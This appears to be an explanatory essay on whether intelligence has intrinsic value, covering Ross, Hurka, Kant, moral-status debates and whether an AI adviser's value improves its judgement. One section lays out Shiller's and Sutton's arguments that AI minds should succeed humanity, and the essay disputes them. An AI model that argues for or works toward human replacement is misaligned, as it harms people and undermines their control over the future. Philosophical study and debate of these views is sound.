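In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross concluded that four things are intrinsically good: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. He asked readers to compare two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure. People in one understand the laws of nature far better than people in the other, and he thought nobody could doubt that their universe was better. But he also thought that a universe without any minds would contain nothing good, so a theorem-prover that feels nothing has value on his view only if it can have a mind.

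W. D. Ross ranked knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts, and certain knowledge above opinions that are merely correct, according to *William David Ross* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought such opinions always rest partly on things like hopes and fears. The entry's counterexample is someone who studies excellent polling data, becomes 84 percent confident that a candidate will win, and turns out to be right. An AI system's predictions about a patient would at best be correct opinions rather than certain knowledge, so Ross would have ranked them low however accurate they were.

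Ross also limited the value of knowledge. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that knowledge as a mere condition of the intellect is no better than pleasure, and that it is better only when it fulfils a desire to know. In his later *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he replaced knowledge on his list with intellectual and aesthetic activities, which brought him closer to Aristotle. In the earlier book, he had ranked virtue infinitely above both bare knowledge and pleasure. In *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, Skelton (2024) finds this ranking implausible because preventing a great deal of suffering seems worth a small loss of virtue.

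Hurka's version of perfectionism values knowledge and achievement, both of which involve a match between a mind and the world. A person with knowledge has beliefs that fit the facts, and a person who achieves something makes the facts fit a goal. Both are also better when they are organised in layers. Understanding gravity is better than memorising a telephone directory because it explains other things, such as tides, orbits and falling apples. Similarly, building an orchestra from nothing involves hundreds of smaller goals, each serving a larger one.

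The theorem-prover might do very well by these standards. If a thing without feelings can have beliefs and goals, the machine has deep knowledge and many difficult achievements. Hurka also sees no contradiction in finding value without conscious minds, for example in a living forest after the last human has died. But he describes views on which excellences such as knowledge and achievement have little value unless someone enjoys them for their own sake, as Mill thought about reading poetry. On those views the machine's knowledge would have little or no value.

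### Hedonists, desire theorists and Kant

Hedonists think the theorem-prover and the rock are worth the same, because neither feels pleasure. For them, intelligence is valuable only as a means, for instance when it leads to better anaesthetics. Henry Sidgwick supported this view by observing that people honour branches of knowledge roughly in proportion to how useful or enjoyable they are.

Perfectionists answer with Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would stimulate a person's brain to give them the illusion of any life they liked. A user might feel the joy of discovering a theorem without having discovered anything. Most people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they want to understand things, not just feel that they do.

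Hedonists can reply that people may just be attached to the life they have. In a 2010 study by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, many participants who imagined learning they were already in an experience machine chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's example, but not everyone stayed, and someone who preferred to stay with an illusory family might still have wished the family were real.

On a desire theory, intelligence is good for those who want it. John Rawls imagined a man who solves hard mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. Rawls accepted that counting grass might be what is good for him. A perfectionist would say that he is wasting a fine mind. The desire theorist can reply that the man has lost nothing he cares about. But the perfectionist can answer that parents would be sorry if their gifted child ended up that way, and not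 only because their own hopes were disappointed. If a machine can want things without feeling anything, desire theorists may also have to say that the theorem-prover's proofs are good for it.

Immanuel Kant thought that intelligence is good only conditionally. He began the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. He wrote that intelligence, wit and judgement are good in many ways but can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is not good. He added that a scoundrel's cool-headedness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable.

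Perfectionists can accept that intelligence makes a scoundrel more dangerous, because that is a claim about its consequences. They need to reject only the claim that it makes him worse in himself. They might say that a brilliant fraud contains a small good, the skilful reasoning, and a much greater evil, the malice. Hurka describes the same disagreement about a torturer's pleasure. Some philosophers count the pleasure as a good that the cruelty outweighs, while others think the cruelty destroys its value.

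To choose between these views, suppose two men with equally bad motives each steal $50,000 from a pensioner. One succeeds through an ingenious plan, and the other succeeds through luck despite a clumsy one. If intelligence is good wherever it occurs, the ingenious theft is slightly less bad. Most people would probably side with Kant and deny this. Their enjoyment of films about ingenious bank robberies may not show otherwise, because those films usually make the robbers likeable and leave out victims like the pensioner.

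### Do more intelligent beings matter more?

Even if intelligence is good in itself, having it need not make a person matter more than others. A beautiful singing voice may also be good in itself, but a doctor should not give a gifted singer more morphine than a tone-deaf patient in the same pain.

Some philosophers think that mental abilities affect moral status, meaning how much a being matters morally for its own sake. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal suffering counts equally, whoever feels it. He reasoned that if greater intelligence doesn't entitle one person to exploit another, it can't entitle humans to exploit animals. But he thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that is aware of itself over time and has plans for its future. Since some humans with profound cognitive disabilities may have less of this awareness than some animals, he has proposed giving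 up the belief that all human lives have equal value.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan holds that everyone whose mental capacities reach a certain threshold has the same worth, so killing a genius is no worse than killing anyone else above it. Below the threshold, how wrong a killing is depends on how much good the victim's future would have held and how closely the victim's mind is connected with that future. McMahan places some humans with the most severe cognitive impairments below the threshold, along with animals of similar capacities. On his view, a mind far above the threshold would not automatically matter more than an ordinary person.

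The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects that Singer and McMahan describe people like Sesha without knowing them. Sesha does not speak, but she loves music and is deeply affectionate. Kittay also rejects the idea that moral status depends only on a being's own mental capacities. She thinks people matter partly because of their relationships, and that anyone who survives infancy is some mother's child. Licia Carlson, who also writes on intellectual disability, objects to how philosophers use disabled people as test cases in arguments about animals.

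McMahan replies that being Sesha's mother gives Kittay special reasons to care for her, but that this relationship doesn't explain why strangers must treat Sesha as an equal. Kittay answers that strangers must recognise Sesha as someone's child, as they would want others to recognise their own children. This is a natural way to think about people, but its implications for an intelligent machine that nobody raised are less clear.

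Kittay's objection about knowledge is harder to answer. A philosopher who had read only Sesha's diagnosis could easily conclude that her life contained little of value, and would be wrong about what was good for her because he had never seen her listen to Beethoven.

### Should more intelligent successors replace us?

Some writers think that humans should make way for better minds if such minds are possible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gradually gained momentum. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) acknowledges that if AI systems become smarter and more capable than people, standing in their way might seem parochial and selfish, but it rejects that conclusion and urges people not to abdicate their responsibilities.

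Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument for replacement:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody could satisfy, so these beings could have much better lives than ours.
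3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The same land, energy and materials could support better lives if artificial beings used them instead of humans.
5. So humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller suggests that people could have fewer children in each generation until there were none. He does not propose to kill anyone or force anyone to go along with this, and he leaves open whether going along would be a duty or just the decent thing to do.

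Shiller defends the third step by comparing it with a principle most people accept. It would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit, even though the people who suffered would not have existed without our decision. If we must not make the future much worse for a small gain, he thinks, it is hard to see why we would not also have to make it much better when that requires only a small sacrifice.

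This argument appeals to well-being and does not assume that intelligence is good in itself. If brilliant minds tended to be miserable and simple ones flourished, it would favour creating the simple ones.

Shiller replies to several objections. If struggle and imperfection make life better, designers could give artificial beings the right amount of both. Even if medicine could perfect humans, they would still need food and space, and it would probably be easier to create new beings than to repair bodies not designed for repair. Artificial beings could also be more varied than humans, and a small human community could remain to preserve what humans add to the world's diversity.

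It is less clear that people would lose little by dying out. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would lose its point for them if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Shiller expects the last humans to have their artificial progeny for company. A music teacher might be content to pass on what she knows to an artificial pupil who loved the cello, but many people would want human grandchildren. Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, so whether his argument works depends partly on how strongly people feel about this.

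The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents, for example, do not want to exchange their child for a happier one. Shiller suspects that attachment to our own species is a bias like racism. But loving a particular child is not a prejudice against other children, and someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that other kinds of mind matter less.

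*Eigenism* (2026) raises a different worry by adapting Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" to AI. Suppose Earth could support either 10 billion people whose lives are worth 50 units each, or a trillion artificial minds whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each. The people's well-being totals 500 billion units and the artificial minds' totals a trillion, so anyone who compares the outcomes only by adding up well-being must prefer the artificial minds. This is a strong objection to that method, but Shiller can avoid it because he requires each artificial life to be significantly better than a human one.

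*Eigenism* would avoid the replacement of humanity by giving the most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. A billion identical copies would therefore add little. This protects humanity as a whole, but it seems to give less weight to a person with no unusual talents, and Kittay would have good reason to reject that.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, relies more on what he thinks will happen. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the next big step in the universe's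 development and says people should embrace it with courage and pride.

His last premise is doubtful as it stands, since the most intelligent people alive are rarely the most powerful. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it did between humans and other apes. But even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, since death is also inevitable and people reasonably try to delay it.

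Sutton also welcomes succession because he thinks that understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, that humanity's record is poor, and that we can choose to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He added that someone in tsarist Russia who saw the need for change should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. This is an important concession, because it means people could refuse succession.

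### Would intrinsic value make an agent a better judge?

Even if the theorem-prover has enormous intrinsic value, it has no information about the music teacher and could not tell her whether to accept chemotherapy. A great painting may also have intrinsic value without being able to give medical advice.

Adding intrinsic value to an agent does not improve its judgement. Two advisers might give every patient exactly the same advice, though one understands each case and delights in understanding it while the other feels nothing. Plato, Aristotle and Ross would all find more to value in the first, but a patient would fare equally well with either.

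The knowledge that the philosophers Ross and Hurka value most may be the wrong kind for judging someone's interests. They rank general principles above particular facts because principles explain more, but judging the teacher's interests depends largely on particular facts, such as how much she would miss her quartet on Sundays.

An adviser that valued intellect above everything else might judge a patient's interests worse as a result. If one drug risked numbing her fingers and another risked slightly dulling her mind, the adviser would recommend the first, though she might much prefer to keep the feeling in her fingers.

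Aristotle thought contemplation was the best activity, but he did not think it made anyone a good judge of interests. He noted that people called the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras wise but not prudent, because they knew remarkable and difficult things without knowing what was good for themselves.
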